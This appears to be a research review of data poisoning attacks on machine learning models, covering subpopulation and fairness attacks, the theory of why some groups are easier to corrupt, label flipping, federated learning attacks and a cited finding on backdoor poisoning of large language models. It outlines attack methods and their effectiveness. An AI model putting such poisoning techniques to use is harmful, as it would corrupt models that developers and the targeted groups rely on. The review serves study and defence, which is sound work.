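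Rose and colleagues used model-targeted poisoning, which adds points until the victim model is close enough to the target model. They also tested whether the KKT attack could do the same job with fewer points. The KKT attack can be aimed at a subgroup, as Koh and colleagues expected, but it never matched model-targeted poisoning with fewer points in 12,317 attacks on synthetic groups and 2,736 on groups in the Adult dataset.

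Attacks on individual images also work better when the images come from one cluster. Witches' Brew is a poisoning method designed to make a network misclassify specific images. Jagielski and colleagues used it to target sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 500 poisoned images. On average, the network misclassified 13.4% of the targets when they came from a single cluster and 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class. Errors apparently spread more easily within a cluster than across a whole class.

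### Damage on four datasets

The strongest results come from ClusterMatch. For the table, the researchers retrained all layers of VGG-16 on the two image datasets and of BERT, a pretrained language model, on the IMDB film reviews. The Adult model is again the small network. All figures are in percentage points. Collateral damage is the average for attacks on the five worst-hit groups at α = 1.

| Dataset | Worst group, α = 1 | Five worst, α = 1 | Worst group, α = 2 | Five worst, α = 2 | Collateral damage |
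|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | 50.0 | 38.5 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| UCI Adult | 37.5 | 34.3 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| IMDB | 20.4 | 12.9 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

These attacks used few poisoned examples. The 74-point loss on CIFAR-10 took 126 mislabelled images in a training set of 25,000, or 0.5%. On UTKFace, 29 images among 7,000 raised one group's error by 50 points. Jagielski and colleagues report 48 poisoned examples for the 66.7-point loss on Adult, but 48 is the average size of the group, so an attack with α = 2 would have needed about 97. On IMDB, the 50.6-point loss took roughly 260 reviews, or 2% of the training set.

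Doubling the poison from α = 1 to α = 2 greatly increased the damage on IMDB but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10. In a few cases the damage fell. The researchers attribute this to the unpredictability of neural network training, since the damage to simpler, convex models always rose with α. The worst group at one poisoning rate also may not be the worst at another, so a row of the table doesn't necessarily follow a single group.

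The collateral damage of 1.3 points applies to far more images than the 61.6-point loss on the target group. The five worst-hit groups on CIFAR-10 had about 181 training images each, or 0.7% of the data. If their share of the test set is similar, a loss of 61.6 points on such a group adds about 0.45 errors per 100 test images, while the collateral damage adds about 1.3. Roughly three quarters of the extra errors therefore fell outside the target group. On UTKFace, the same calculation puts more than 90% of them outside. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between training runs. The attacks were still well aimed in the sense that images in the target group were far more likely to be misclassified than other images.

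The headline figures also cover only the worst-hit of many groups. On CIFAR-10, the ten worst groups lost 51.8 points on average. Combined with the averages for the top one and top five, this implies that the groups ranked sixth to tenth averaged a loss of about 42 points, and that none of the other 90 lost more than that. An attacker willing to damage any group can test the attack on the auxiliary data and pick a vulnerable one, but an attacker with a particular group in mind is limited to the damage possible on that group. On IMDB, the researchers tested only a sample of clusters because each run took so long.

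The worst cases probably look slightly worse than they are because of chance. A group with 29 of the 7,000 training images in UTKFace would have about 25 in the test set, so each test image accounts for four percentage points. The worst-hit of the 100 groups is likely to have had some bad luck with its test images as well as a real vulnerability.

More poison did not help an attacker who found the CIFAR-10 clusters with ResNet-50 rather than the victim's network. As the poisoning rate α rose from 0.5 to 2, damage to the five worst-hit groups stayed at about 16 points, with collateral damage of at most 2 points. Extra poison apparently can't make up for clusters that don't match how the victim model represents the data.

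*(A)iSpy* extended the attack to larger classification tasks in 2026. The attacker targeted clusters of images in CIFAR-100 and in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tried to make the network give every image in a cluster one chosen label. Almost all of the targeted images received that label, while overall accuracy remained at 76–77% on CIFAR-100 and 80–81% on ImageNet. However, this attacker had far more power than the one in the 2020 experiments, because the malicious code ran inside the training software. The result confirms that a network can fail on one cluster of a large dataset and keep working elsewhere, but it is little evidence of whether an outsider could cause this by contributing records.

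### Changing the images as well as the labels

An attacker who can alter pixels may be able to do more damage with each poisoned image. Jagielski and colleagues tried two methods, both of which start from ordinary mislabelled images. Gradient optimisation changes the pixels so that a single training step on the poisoned images would shift the network's weights in a way that raises the loss on the target group as much as possible. The influence method also takes the curvature of the loss into account, which should give a better estimate of the weights at the end of training but takes much more computation.

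In tests on ten groups from UTKFace at α = 1, with only the last layer of VGG-16 trained, plain label flipping caused 8.4 points of damage, gradient optimisation 15.5 and the influence method 38.6. Gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds per attack, and the influence method 5.4 hours.

The advantage disappeared when the victim retrained the whole network. Label flipping, the crudest method, was the best one tested on these larger networks, causing 23.5 points of damage compared with 18.2 for gradient optimisation. The influence method would have taken more than a day per attack. Gradient optimisation and the influence method both predict the effect of poison from the state of the network before the attack, which becomes unreliable when millions of weights can change.

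### Demographic groups

Some of the groups in the FeatureMatch experiments are ones that anti-discrimination law or an ordinary fairness review might cover. On UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. The researchers limited the annotated groups in this dataset to 10 to 100 records each, so the attack needed at most 200 false records.

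The most vulnerable annotated group in UTKFace was people over 60 in the dataset's "Other" category, which covers Latino and Middle Eastern faces. The model's accuracy at recognising their gender fell from 100% to 60%, compared with a drop of 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The 40-point loss probably rests on very few photographs, because the worst-hit annotated group lost exactly 40.0 points at all three poisoning rates. Such a match is much more likely in a test group of only five or ten members than in a large one.

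Clusters can also correspond to demographic groups. Jagielski and colleagues inspected UTKFace clusters and found that one contained mostly older white men and another contained mostly men with beards or darker skin.

### Attacks on fairness measures

A subpopulation attack makes a model less fair as a side effect of raising one group's error. Other researchers have attacked fairness directly, by choosing a measure that compares two groups and poisoning the data to worsen the model's result on that measure.

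Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) used disparate impact in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. Disparate impact is the rate at which an unprivileged group receives the favourable prediction, divided by the rate for a privileged group. If 30% of the unprivileged group and 60% of the privileged group receive it, the ratio is 0.5. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

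Their attacker solves a bilevel problem like the one behind the influence attack, but with a different goal. The attacker takes a validation set and replaces the true labels with "favourable" for every member of the unprivileged group and "unfavourable" for every member of the privileged group. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that make the trained model disagree with these labels as strongly as possible. A model that disagrees with all of them gives unfavourable predictions to the whole unprivileged group and favourable ones to the whole privileged group. A weight in the formula stops the larger group from dominating.

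Solans and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether a person will be rearrested within two years. The poison widened the gap between groups with a fairly modest effect on overall accuracy. An attack designed only to lower accuracy affected the gap much less. The attack still worked when the attacker had no access to the victim's model or training data, but above about 20% poison it became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy so much that the developer would probably notice. Poison points built against logistic regression also worked well against SVMs and naive Bayes classifiers, and less well against decision trees and random forests.

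An attack can widen the gap between groups without causing more errors for the disadvantaged group. In the synthetic experiments of Solans and colleagues, unprivileged people who deserved the favourable outcome were slightly more likely to get it after the attack. The gap grew because the model gave the favourable outcome to many more privileged people who did not deserve it. Under the definition of a subpopulation attack, the target damage here would fall mainly on the privileged group, even though the unprivileged group is at a relative disadvantage.

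This work attacked ordinary classifiers, although Jagielski and colleagues describe it as an attack on models designed to satisfy fairness constraints. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) did attack constrained models, but the attacker aimed to lower accuracy on all the data.

The experiments use equalized odds as the fairness constraint. A model satisfies it if, for each true label, the error rate is the same in both groups. The fairness gap is the larger of the two differences in error rate between the groups, one for each true label. Developers usually allow a small gap, δ, and enforce that limit on the training data.

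This gives a few records in a small group a lot of influence. Suppose a minority group has 200 records with a positive label, and the model gets 10% of them wrong. An attacker adds 200 more that the model also gets wrong, which raises the error rate on the group's positive records to 55%. The developer's algorithm now has to close the gap between the two groups' error rates, either by fitting the poisoned records or by making more mistakes on the majority. If the group had started with 2,000 such records, the same 200 additions would raise its error rate to only about 18%.

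The most effective attack that Chang and colleagues found on COMPAS put most of its points among Black defendants with a positive label, the smallest of the four combinations of race and label. An unconstrained model got nearly all of the poisoned points wrong, in effect ignoring them. The constrained models could not do this, and their accuracy fell most on white defendants, who made up 61% of the training data. With 20% poison, the constrained models were hardly better than one that gives everybody the same prediction.

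The attack also undid the fairness that the constraint was supposed to provide. The next table gives the fairness gap on test data before and after an attack with 10% poison. The attacker could choose which genuine records to add but could not change any features or labels.

| Model | Gap without attack | Gap after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
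| δ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| δ = 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Without poison, the constraint reduced the gap by about half or more. With poison, every constrained model was less fair than the unconstrained one, and the strictest constraint gave the worst result. The models satisfied their constraints on the poisoned training data, but that data no longer resembled the test set.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for raw data. Chang and colleagues removed the records that were hardest for a model from the clean training and test sets, then made them available to the attacker. In practice, a training set would already contain some such records, so adding more would change it less. However, adding hard records at random did little damage, so the choice of records also mattered.

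*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) returned to unconstrained models with an attack that uses no gradients, so it also works on decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The attacker wants the model to predict the favourable outcome for every member of one group and the unfavourable outcome for every member of the other. In each round, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds people whose predictions don't fit this pattern, and adds copies of their records, relabelled to fit it.

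They justify the method with a proof for naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies together the evidence from each feature. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and half of each group has the favourable label. Group membership then has no effect on the prediction. If an attacker adds 100 favourable records to the first group and 100 unfavourable ones to the second, the first group has three quarters of all the favourable labels and one quarter of the unfavourable ones. Membership of the first group now multiplies the odds of a favourable prediction by three. This factor grows without limit as the attacker adds more records, and eventually outweighs all the other features. But even a factor of three takes as many poisoned records as clean ones in this example. With 10 additions to each group instead of 100, the factor is only 1.2.

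The main experiments also used one poisoned record for every clean one. On COMPAS and two smaller datasets, the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions grew by 11 to 79 percentage points, depending on the dataset and classifier, and accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points. A developer would notice most of these losses, although Chan and Tong present the attack as stealthy. For logistic regression on COMPAS, their attack widened the gap by 77 points and lowered accuracy by 28, while an earlier attack they ran for comparison widened it by 61 points and lowered accuracy by 13.

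The attacker's ideal model would be hard to hide. It would predict the favourable outcome for one gender and the unfavourable outcome for the other, which would be right for about 51% of the COMPAS training records, 59% in the drug-use dataset and 62% in the German credit dataset. Such groups contain a large part of the data, so changing most of their predictions also changes overall accuracy. By contrast, the five worst-hit clusters in the CIFAR-10 experiments each held about 0.7% of the images on average, and even complete failure on a cluster of that size would have lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

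## Why some groups are easier to corrupt than others

The attacks of Jagielski and colleagues did far more damage to some groups than to others at the same group poisoning rate. The poisoned records have to outweigh the correct records inside the group, and often also records outside it that help the model reach the right answers. The simplest theory of these attacks accounts only for the records inside the group.

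### Groups decided by majority vote

Suppose a learner gives every member of a group whichever of two labels is more common in that group's training records. One group has 20 training records, all labeled correctly. If an attacker flips 11 of those labels, 9 are right and 11 are wrong, so the learner mislabels the whole group. An attacker who can only add records needs 21 with the wrong label. If 4 of the original 20 labels were already wrong, 7 flips or 13 additions would be enough.

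Jagielski and colleagues used a learner of this kind to prove a general result about n training records drawn from k groups. They assume that:

- the groups don't overlap, and the learner knows each record's group;
- there are only two labels;
- the learner is "locally dependent", meaning that it chooses a group's label using only the training labels in that group;
- it chooses the label that gives the fewest errors there.

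Under these conditions, an attacker can always corrupt some group by adding at most n/k records. The smallest group has at most n/k members, because k groups larger than that would contain more than n records in total. The attacker copies every record in the smallest group and gives each copy the opposite label. The learner then has equal numbers of both labels and can't tell which are genuine. This only produces a tie, so if the original labels all agree, the attacker may need one more record to give the false label a majority.

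The limit of n/k is much too high when groups differ in size. In an example from the paper, 1,000 records come from five groups, and the smallest group has a 1% share. Here n/k is 200, but the smallest group averages about 10 records and will almost never have more than 20, so about 20 additions are nearly always enough.

Gupta and colleagues extended the result from the smallest group to any group, for an attacker who flips labels. They put the attack at 2πn flips, where n is the number of records in the data and π is the group's share of them. That is twice the group's expected size, so the attacker would usually run out of labels to flip. Their proof only requires flipping more than half of the group's labels, which is 11 in a group of 20. The theorem covers learners that treat all members of a group exactly alike. The researchers expect learners that come close to this to be vulnerable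 too, but haven't proved it.

Earlier theoretical work found local dependence in nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than they need. It is still a conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave this way. Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why their theorem may not describe practice. First, a real model may not make a single decision for a whole group, and in their experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two poisoned records for every clean one. Second, the theorem applies only to defences without human input. People could detect an attack with a carefully annotated validation set if they knew which groups to include.

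If majority voting alone determined when a group fails, every correctly labelled group would fail at about the same group poisoning rate, just above α = 1 for additions, and records outside the group would make no difference.

### Measuring difficulty with a linear classifier

Rose and colleagues studied the linear SVM, a model in which outside records do matter. They defined a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned points that makes the SVM misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the number of clean training points. This is the lowest overall poisoning rate, ε, at which an attack succeeds. They chose half because a few outliers often determined the result when they required every member to be misclassified. They excluded groups in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the members.

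Nobody can calculate this minimum directly, so the researchers estimated it with the best attack they had. That was model-targeted poisoning, which Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, had introduced. Once the attacker has a target model, the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data and all the poisoned points added so far.
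2. Search all possible features and labels for the record whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target model by the largest amount.
3. Add that record to the training data.

Each new record penalises the current model where it differs most from the target. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues proved that the trained model gets arbitrarily close to the target as the attacker adds records, if some training data could produce the target. Unlike the KKT attack, this method doesn't require the attacker to fix the number of records in advance.

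The table compares the two attacks on three groups of low earners in the Adult dataset, all of whom the clean models classified correctly. Both attacks used the same target models and the same number of poisoned points. The figures are the poisoned models' accuracy on each group, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Classifier | Group | Poisoned points | Accuracy after model-targeted poisoning | Accuracy after KKT attack |
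|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | A | 1,866 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| SVM | B | 2,097 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| SVM | C | 2,163 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Logistic regression | A | 2,005 | 0.4% | 24.3% |
| Logistic regression | B | 1,630 | 0.5% | 95.8% |
| Logistic regression | C | 2,428 | 0.6% | 60.2% |

The KKT attack sometimes did better with fewer points. Against the SVM on group A, it cut accuracy to 1.1% with about 1,500 points but did worse with the full 1,866. Model-targeted poisoning cut accuracy to 2.7% in the same comparison. Suya and colleagues think the KKT attack fails because it is designed to produce the target model exactly, which may be impossible with the number of points available. With logistic regression, its optimisation problem is also no longer convex.

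These attacks are large, with the poison amounting to between 10% and 16% of the 15,682 clean training records. The attacker also knew all of the clean data and could invent any record. Rose and colleagues found that the KKT attack never needed fewer points, but they tried it at only five poisoning budgets for each target model.

The difficulty scores are upper limits, because other target models might allow attacks that need less poisoned data. For 30% of the synthetic groups, the attack that needed the least came from a second run of model-targeted poisoning, which used the model from the first run as its target.

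### When the rest of the data resists

Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of random labels. They then split each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the negatively labeled members of each cluster.

Groups were easier to attack in datasets where the classes overlapped. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, corrupting even the hardest group shown took only 70 poisoned points, or 3.5%. When classes overlap, many records lie close to the boundary, so a small shift in it is enough to misclassify them. When classes are well separated, the attacker has to move the boundary much further, and the group's position matters more. In one dataset of this kind, the amount of poisoning needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%, depending on the group.

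The best predictor of a group's difficulty was the model loss difference. To calculate it, the researchers looked for models that misclassify at least half of the group and took the one with the lowest loss on the clean training data. They then subtracted the clean model's loss on that data from this model's loss. The difference is small when a model can fail on the group and still fit the rest of the data well.

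A lower bound from Suya and colleagues helps explain why some groups are easier to corrupt than others. Training produces the attacker's target model only if no other model has a lower total loss on the clean and poisoned data. On the clean data, the target model's total loss is higher than the clean model's by an amount D. Each poisoned point can offset at most M of that difference, where M is the largest amount by which any one record's loss can be lower under the target model than under the clean model. Ignoring regularisation, the attacker therefore needs at least D/M poisoned points.

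For example, if D is 300 and M is 3, the attacker needs at least 100 points. If another group's target model has a D of 60 and the same M, the minimum is 20. In the SVM attacks on the three Adult groups, model-targeted poisoning used only 12% to 16% more points than the lower bound.

The loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty on both the synthetic data and Adult. Group size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group did not, at least when Rose and colleagues considered them one at a time. Jagielski and colleagues had suggested that groups near the decision boundary might be easier to attack, but distance from the boundary doesn't show what surrounds a group. In one synthetic dataset, the clean model perfectly classified two groups of similar size and distance from the boundary, yet one took twice as many poisoned points to attack as the other.

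Some of this correlation is built in, because model-targeted poisoning steers training towards a target model and needs more poisoned points when that model fits the clean data poorly. An auditor also cannot work out the loss difference from a description of the group alone, because calculating it involves searching for models that fail on the group. Its main use is to estimate difficulty with less computation than the full attack requires.

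### Why descriptions of groups predict little

Developers would benefit more from knowing which kinds of people or records are at risk. Rose and colleagues looked for patterns in risk across 2,736 groups from the Adult dataset. Each group consisted of low earners who shared up to three characteristics, such as occupation and sex.

High earners often share a group's characteristics without belonging to the group under attack. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, the attack tended to need less poison when there were more of these high earners. This makes sense because the attacker wants the model to predict high incomes, and these people's correct labels already push it toward that prediction. But difficulty still varied widely when high earners made up 20% to 30% of the people with a group's characteristics.

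A group's description can reveal little about how hard the group is to corrupt. For two groups of women in clerical jobs, the descriptions differed only in relationship status. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model had perfect accuracy on both. The group recorded as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, or roughly 1,100 poisoned points, while the group recorded as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02, or roughly 310 points. This is probably because the description covers three characteristics, while the SVM uses 57 numerical features, and the difficulty depends on where all the other records lie in that larger space.

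All of these results are for linear SVMs on fairly simple data, and neural networks are much more flexible.

### Model size

Gupta and colleagues expected larger models to be more vulnerable, because a model with more capacity can memorise the wrong labels of one group without changing its answers elsewhere. They illustrated this with a two-dimensional dataset of many small clusters. When they poisoned one cluster, the boundary of a logistic regression model barely moved, because nearby clusters with correct labels held it in place. A two-layer network with 300 nodes instead bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

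Their 1,626 experiments on real data covered 63 groups in Adult, 32 in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA, with several model sizes for each dataset. The next table shows how much greater the target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, averaged across groups. The differences are relative, so a figure of 45% means that if the smallest model lost 20 points, the largest lost 29.

| Dataset | Models | Extra damage at α = 1 | Extra damage at α = 2 |
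|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four BERT models | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

The trend has many exceptions. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 comment groups, but at least as accurate on the other 11. On CelebA, model size made no difference at α = 1.

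Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups, such as the 314 harmless comments about Buddhists, on which BERT Medium lost 80 points more than BERT Tiny. For the largest groups, the damage at α = 2 differed between models by about 2 points on CivilComments and 1 on CelebA. An attack on a large group changes so many labels that even a small model adapts to it. Groups also differed for reasons other than size. On 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, the gap between models was at most 22 points.

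The smallest groups were hard to poison at any model size. Even at high poisoning rates, average damage was only about 4 points for the smallest groups in CivilComments and 9 for those in CelebA. The full paper makes clear that these attacks mostly fail, because the models don't extend the wrong labels to new members of the group. Gupta and colleagues write in the abstract that attacks on smaller, human-interpretable groups "often go undetected by these models", which could be misread as saying that the attacks are stealthy.

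The majority-vote theory suggests the opposite, that the smallest group is the easiest to corrupt. But it assumes that a model treats all members of a group alike. A network may instead memorise a few dozen wrong labels as individual exceptions, or never learn that those records belong together.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that poisoning small annotated groups appears infeasible. That is probably too strong, because the figures of 4 and 9 points are averages, and Jagielski and colleagues did substantial damage to some annotated Adult groups with at most 100 records. Small clusters can be even more vulnerable. One cluster of 29 face photographs lost 50 points of accuracy.

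The two studies also seem to disagree about group size, but they held different things constant. Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups generally suffered more damage, but the larger groups also received more poison. At α = 2, their attack flips 209 labels in the group of 314 comments and 3,694 in a group of 5,541. The larger group suffered more damage on average, 79 points compared with 48, with almost 18 times as much poison. Rose and colleagues instead fixed the damage and counted the poisoned points needed to cause it. They found no strong link between a group's size and how difficult it was to attack.

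None of these models is large by current standards. ResNet-101, for example, has 45 million parameters. For backdoors in much larger language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow.

### Differences between individual test records

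Vulnerability also varies among individual records of the same class. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation in single-target attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. It is a revised version of a 2025 paper titled *Not All Samples Are Equal*.

The researchers took 100 aeroplane photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set and ran a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels a photograph could be given, 900 in all. Each attack used gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, to make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images. They then trained eight networks for each attack and counted how many gave the photograph the attacker's label.

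The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but few had a rate close to that. About 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular photograph. An attacker who needs one specific image to fail may have a much lower chance than 79%, and a developer may have many images that are almost certain to fail.

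A group's average can hide the same kind of variation. If a poisoned model gets half of a group wrong, it may get the same half wrong in every training run, or it may get each member wrong in about half of the runs. Rose and colleagues' definition of difficulty doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Xu and colleagues could often predict which images were vulnerable without running an attack. They trained 100 networks for 40 passes each over clean data and measured how often the networks classified each test image correctly throughout training. Among aeroplane images, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 the networks classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often.

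Some of that gap may come from images that clean networks already get wrong, where the attacker has little left to do. But a similar gap appeared when the researchers compared only aeroplanes that a fully trained clean network classified correctly with over 98% confidence. Attempts to get these aeroplanes misclassified as birds succeeded 47% of the time on images that networks had classified correctly throughout nearly all of training, and 91% of the time on images with a less consistent record, although final confidence was almost identical for both sets. As with the linear SVMs, the finished model's performance on a target was of little use in predicting how easily an attacker could corrupt it.

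A large poisoning budget can also hide differences in vulnerability. Attacks on dog photographs with 1% poison succeeded 96% of the time on the most consistent images and 99% on the least consistent, but with 0.1% poison the rates were 26% and 66%. More poison doesn't always overcome an image's resistance, though. In another test on ten of the hardest CIFAR-10 images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

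The prediction method failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. In one comparison, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts against the images predicted to be hardest to poison, but in only 25% against those predicted to be easiest. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too few images per class to learn the classes well, which made their predictions during training too erratic to be informative.

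## Corrupting the labels of one class

A class is easy to target because the labels show which records belong to it. In source-to-target label flipping, the attacker relabels some or all records of a source class, such as trucks, as a target class, such as cars, and changes nothing else. If the attack works, a model trained on the data classifies new trucks as cars. The attacker may not need access to the stored labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that outsiders can manipulate the antivirus verdicts that many developers use as labels for malware detectors.

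### How flipped labels move the boundary

Suppose a classifier decides by majority vote among similar training records. The training set has n_s source records and n_t target records, and s(x) and t(x) measure how typical an input x is of each class. Without an attack, the classifier chooses the source label when

n_s · s(x) > n_t · t(x).

If the attacker flips a fraction q of the source labels, those records stop counting towards the source label and start counting towards the target label. The condition becomes

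(1 − 2q) · n_s · s(x) > n_t · t(x).

Flipping a quarter of the source labels therefore moves the boundary as far as deleting half of the source records would. Ambiguous inputs switch to the target label first. An input that looks nothing like the target class keeps its correct label until about half of the source labels are wrong, and beyond that point the model can't predict the source label for any input.

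The same number of flips matters more in a rare class because it makes q larger. Flipping 48 labels affects about 1% of a class with 5,000 records, but 26% of a class with 182. Even with clean labels, if a rare source class has one record for every 31 target records, an input has to be 31 times as typical of the source class as of the target class to get the source label. Flipping 26% of the source labels raises that to 66 times.

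Real networks only approximate this rule, and they may fail to learn a rare class at all.

### The truck experiment

The 182 records in this example are the truck recordings in the training set of *Poisoned Acoustics*. Harrison Dahme trained a small convolutional network on about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. About 8,100 of them are cars (84%) and about 260 are trucks (2.7%); the rest are trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme relabelled trucks as cars at three rates and trained the network with three random seeds at each rate.

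| Trucks relabelled | Share of the 182 training trucks | Test trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | "≈0%" | 87.6% |
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 105% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The last row can't be right, because it lists 192 relabelled trucks and the training set has only 182. The three attack sizes are 0.5%, 1% and 2% of all the recordings, but only some of those were used for training. If 70% were, which would explain the 182 trucks, then 48 flips are about 0.7% of the training labels, not 0.5%. In the largest attack, the code may have relabelled all 182 training trucks and reported the planned number, or it may also have relabelled trucks outside the training set.

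The unchanged accuracy is a bigger problem. If the clean network had recognised every truck, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but with 48 flips it didn't fall at all. Dahme argues that a loss of this size is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. That might explain why a developer would overlook the loss, but accuracy would have stayed unchanged only if random variation had cancelled the loss almost exactly.

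Whether the flips caused the failure depends on how the clean network classified trucks. *Poisoned Acoustics* doesn't report how many trucks it recognised. The paper gives the rate at which it mistook trucks for cars only as approximately zero, without the confidence interval that accompanies the other rates in the table. If Dahme measured this zero, the attack did turn trucks into cars, and overall accuracy didn't fall for some other reason. For example, the clean network may have already mistaken the trucks for buses, so mistaking them for cars didn't lower accuracy. Or it may have mistaken about 37 of the roughly 1,200 test cars for trucks, and the attack corrected those errors.

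If the zero is only an assumption, the clean network may already have classified most trucks as cars. Three results are consistent with this:

- A program that always answers "car" would be right about 84% of the time, so the clean network did only about three points better.
- The attack worked equally well with 26% of the truck labels wrong and with practically all of them wrong. In the calculation above, 26% is enough to change the answer for ambiguous trucks but not for nearly all trucks.
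- In a backdoor version of the attack, Dahme also stamped a white patch on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled trucks. The network then misclassified 94.87% of test trucks, with or without the patch. Dahme concludes that the label flips alone were doing the work, but a network that had never learned to recognise trucks would give the same result.

Deleting the 48 trucks instead of relabelling them would have been a useful control.

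A rate of 94.87% is 37 out of 39, so the test set probably contained only 39 trucks, and 95.7% is 112 out of 117 predictions by three networks. The small sample matters less because the confidence interval for 48 flips runs from 88% to 100%, so most trucks failed even at the lower end.

The experiment shows that a network can misclassify nearly every truck while its overall accuracy looks normal. That finding and the argument for Dahme's proposed remedy, signed data records, both hold whatever caused the failure. But the experiment is weak evidence that 48 wrong labels are enough to cause such a failure.

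### When many participants train one model

Federated learning lets many participants, such as phone owners, train one model without sharing their data. In each of many rounds, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own records, and the server averages the parameters they send back. In the attack that *GShield* (2025) describes, a malicious participant relabels all of its source-class records, trains as usual and returns the resulting parameters. The server never sees the records, so it can't filter them for anomalies.

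Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They used 50 participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats. Every participant held a random sample of the data, so the share of dog labels that were wrong roughly equalled the share of participants who were malicious. The table shows the effect on recall, the share of a class's test records that the model classifies correctly.

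| Malicious participants | Fall in dog recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

When 40% of participants were malicious, dog recall fell to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so losing 69.2 points of recall should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, not 3.9. Gains in other classes must have made up the difference. Most of the gain was probably in cats, because a network that never predicts "dog" can't misclassify a cat as a dog. In a comparison where 10% of participants were malicious, dog recall fell by 6.1 points, cat recall rose by 3.0, and recall on the other eight classes changed by a total of 0.17. A similar gain among cars could have hidden the loss among trucks in Dahme's experiment.

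The dog class collapsed before half of its labels were wrong, probably partly because dogs and cats look similar, so many dogs are near the boundary between the two classes. Chance also matters because only five participants train in each round. If 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, they form a majority in about 31% of rounds, and the model changes quickly with the most recent updates. In the runs comparing final rounds, dog recall averaged 57.5% when at least one malicious participant took part in the last round and 73.1% when none did. Attackers who stopped before round 75 usually did no lasting damage.

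It was hard to predict which pairs of classes would be most vulnerable. The clean network mistook 200 of 1,000 dogs for cats but only 16 of 1,000 aeroplanes for birds. But when 10% of participants were malicious, relabelling aeroplanes as birds reduced recall by 10.2 points, while relabelling dogs as cats reduced it by 7.9.

In practice, participants often hold different kinds of data, and the number of attackers is then a poor guide to the number of wrong labels. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) started with a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketches with about 98% accuracy. Ten participants then retrained its last layer for 50 rounds, and the malicious ones relabelled their circles as donuts.

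| Malicious participants | Circle labels flipped | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five attackers had no effect because they happened to hold few circles, while three attackers who held most of the circles did some damage. The harmless cases fit an earlier finding by Bhagoji and colleagues that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until the attack barely works. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites this finding.

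Flipping 64% of the labels did much less damage than a simple majority vote would predict. The attack's effect was still growing slowly when training ended, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the network's original training set, which may have made them harder to flip. Perifanis and Pavlidis also gave the participants drawings that were difficult for the network, so wrong labels on these may have had little effect on how it classified ordinary circles. Each row is a single run.

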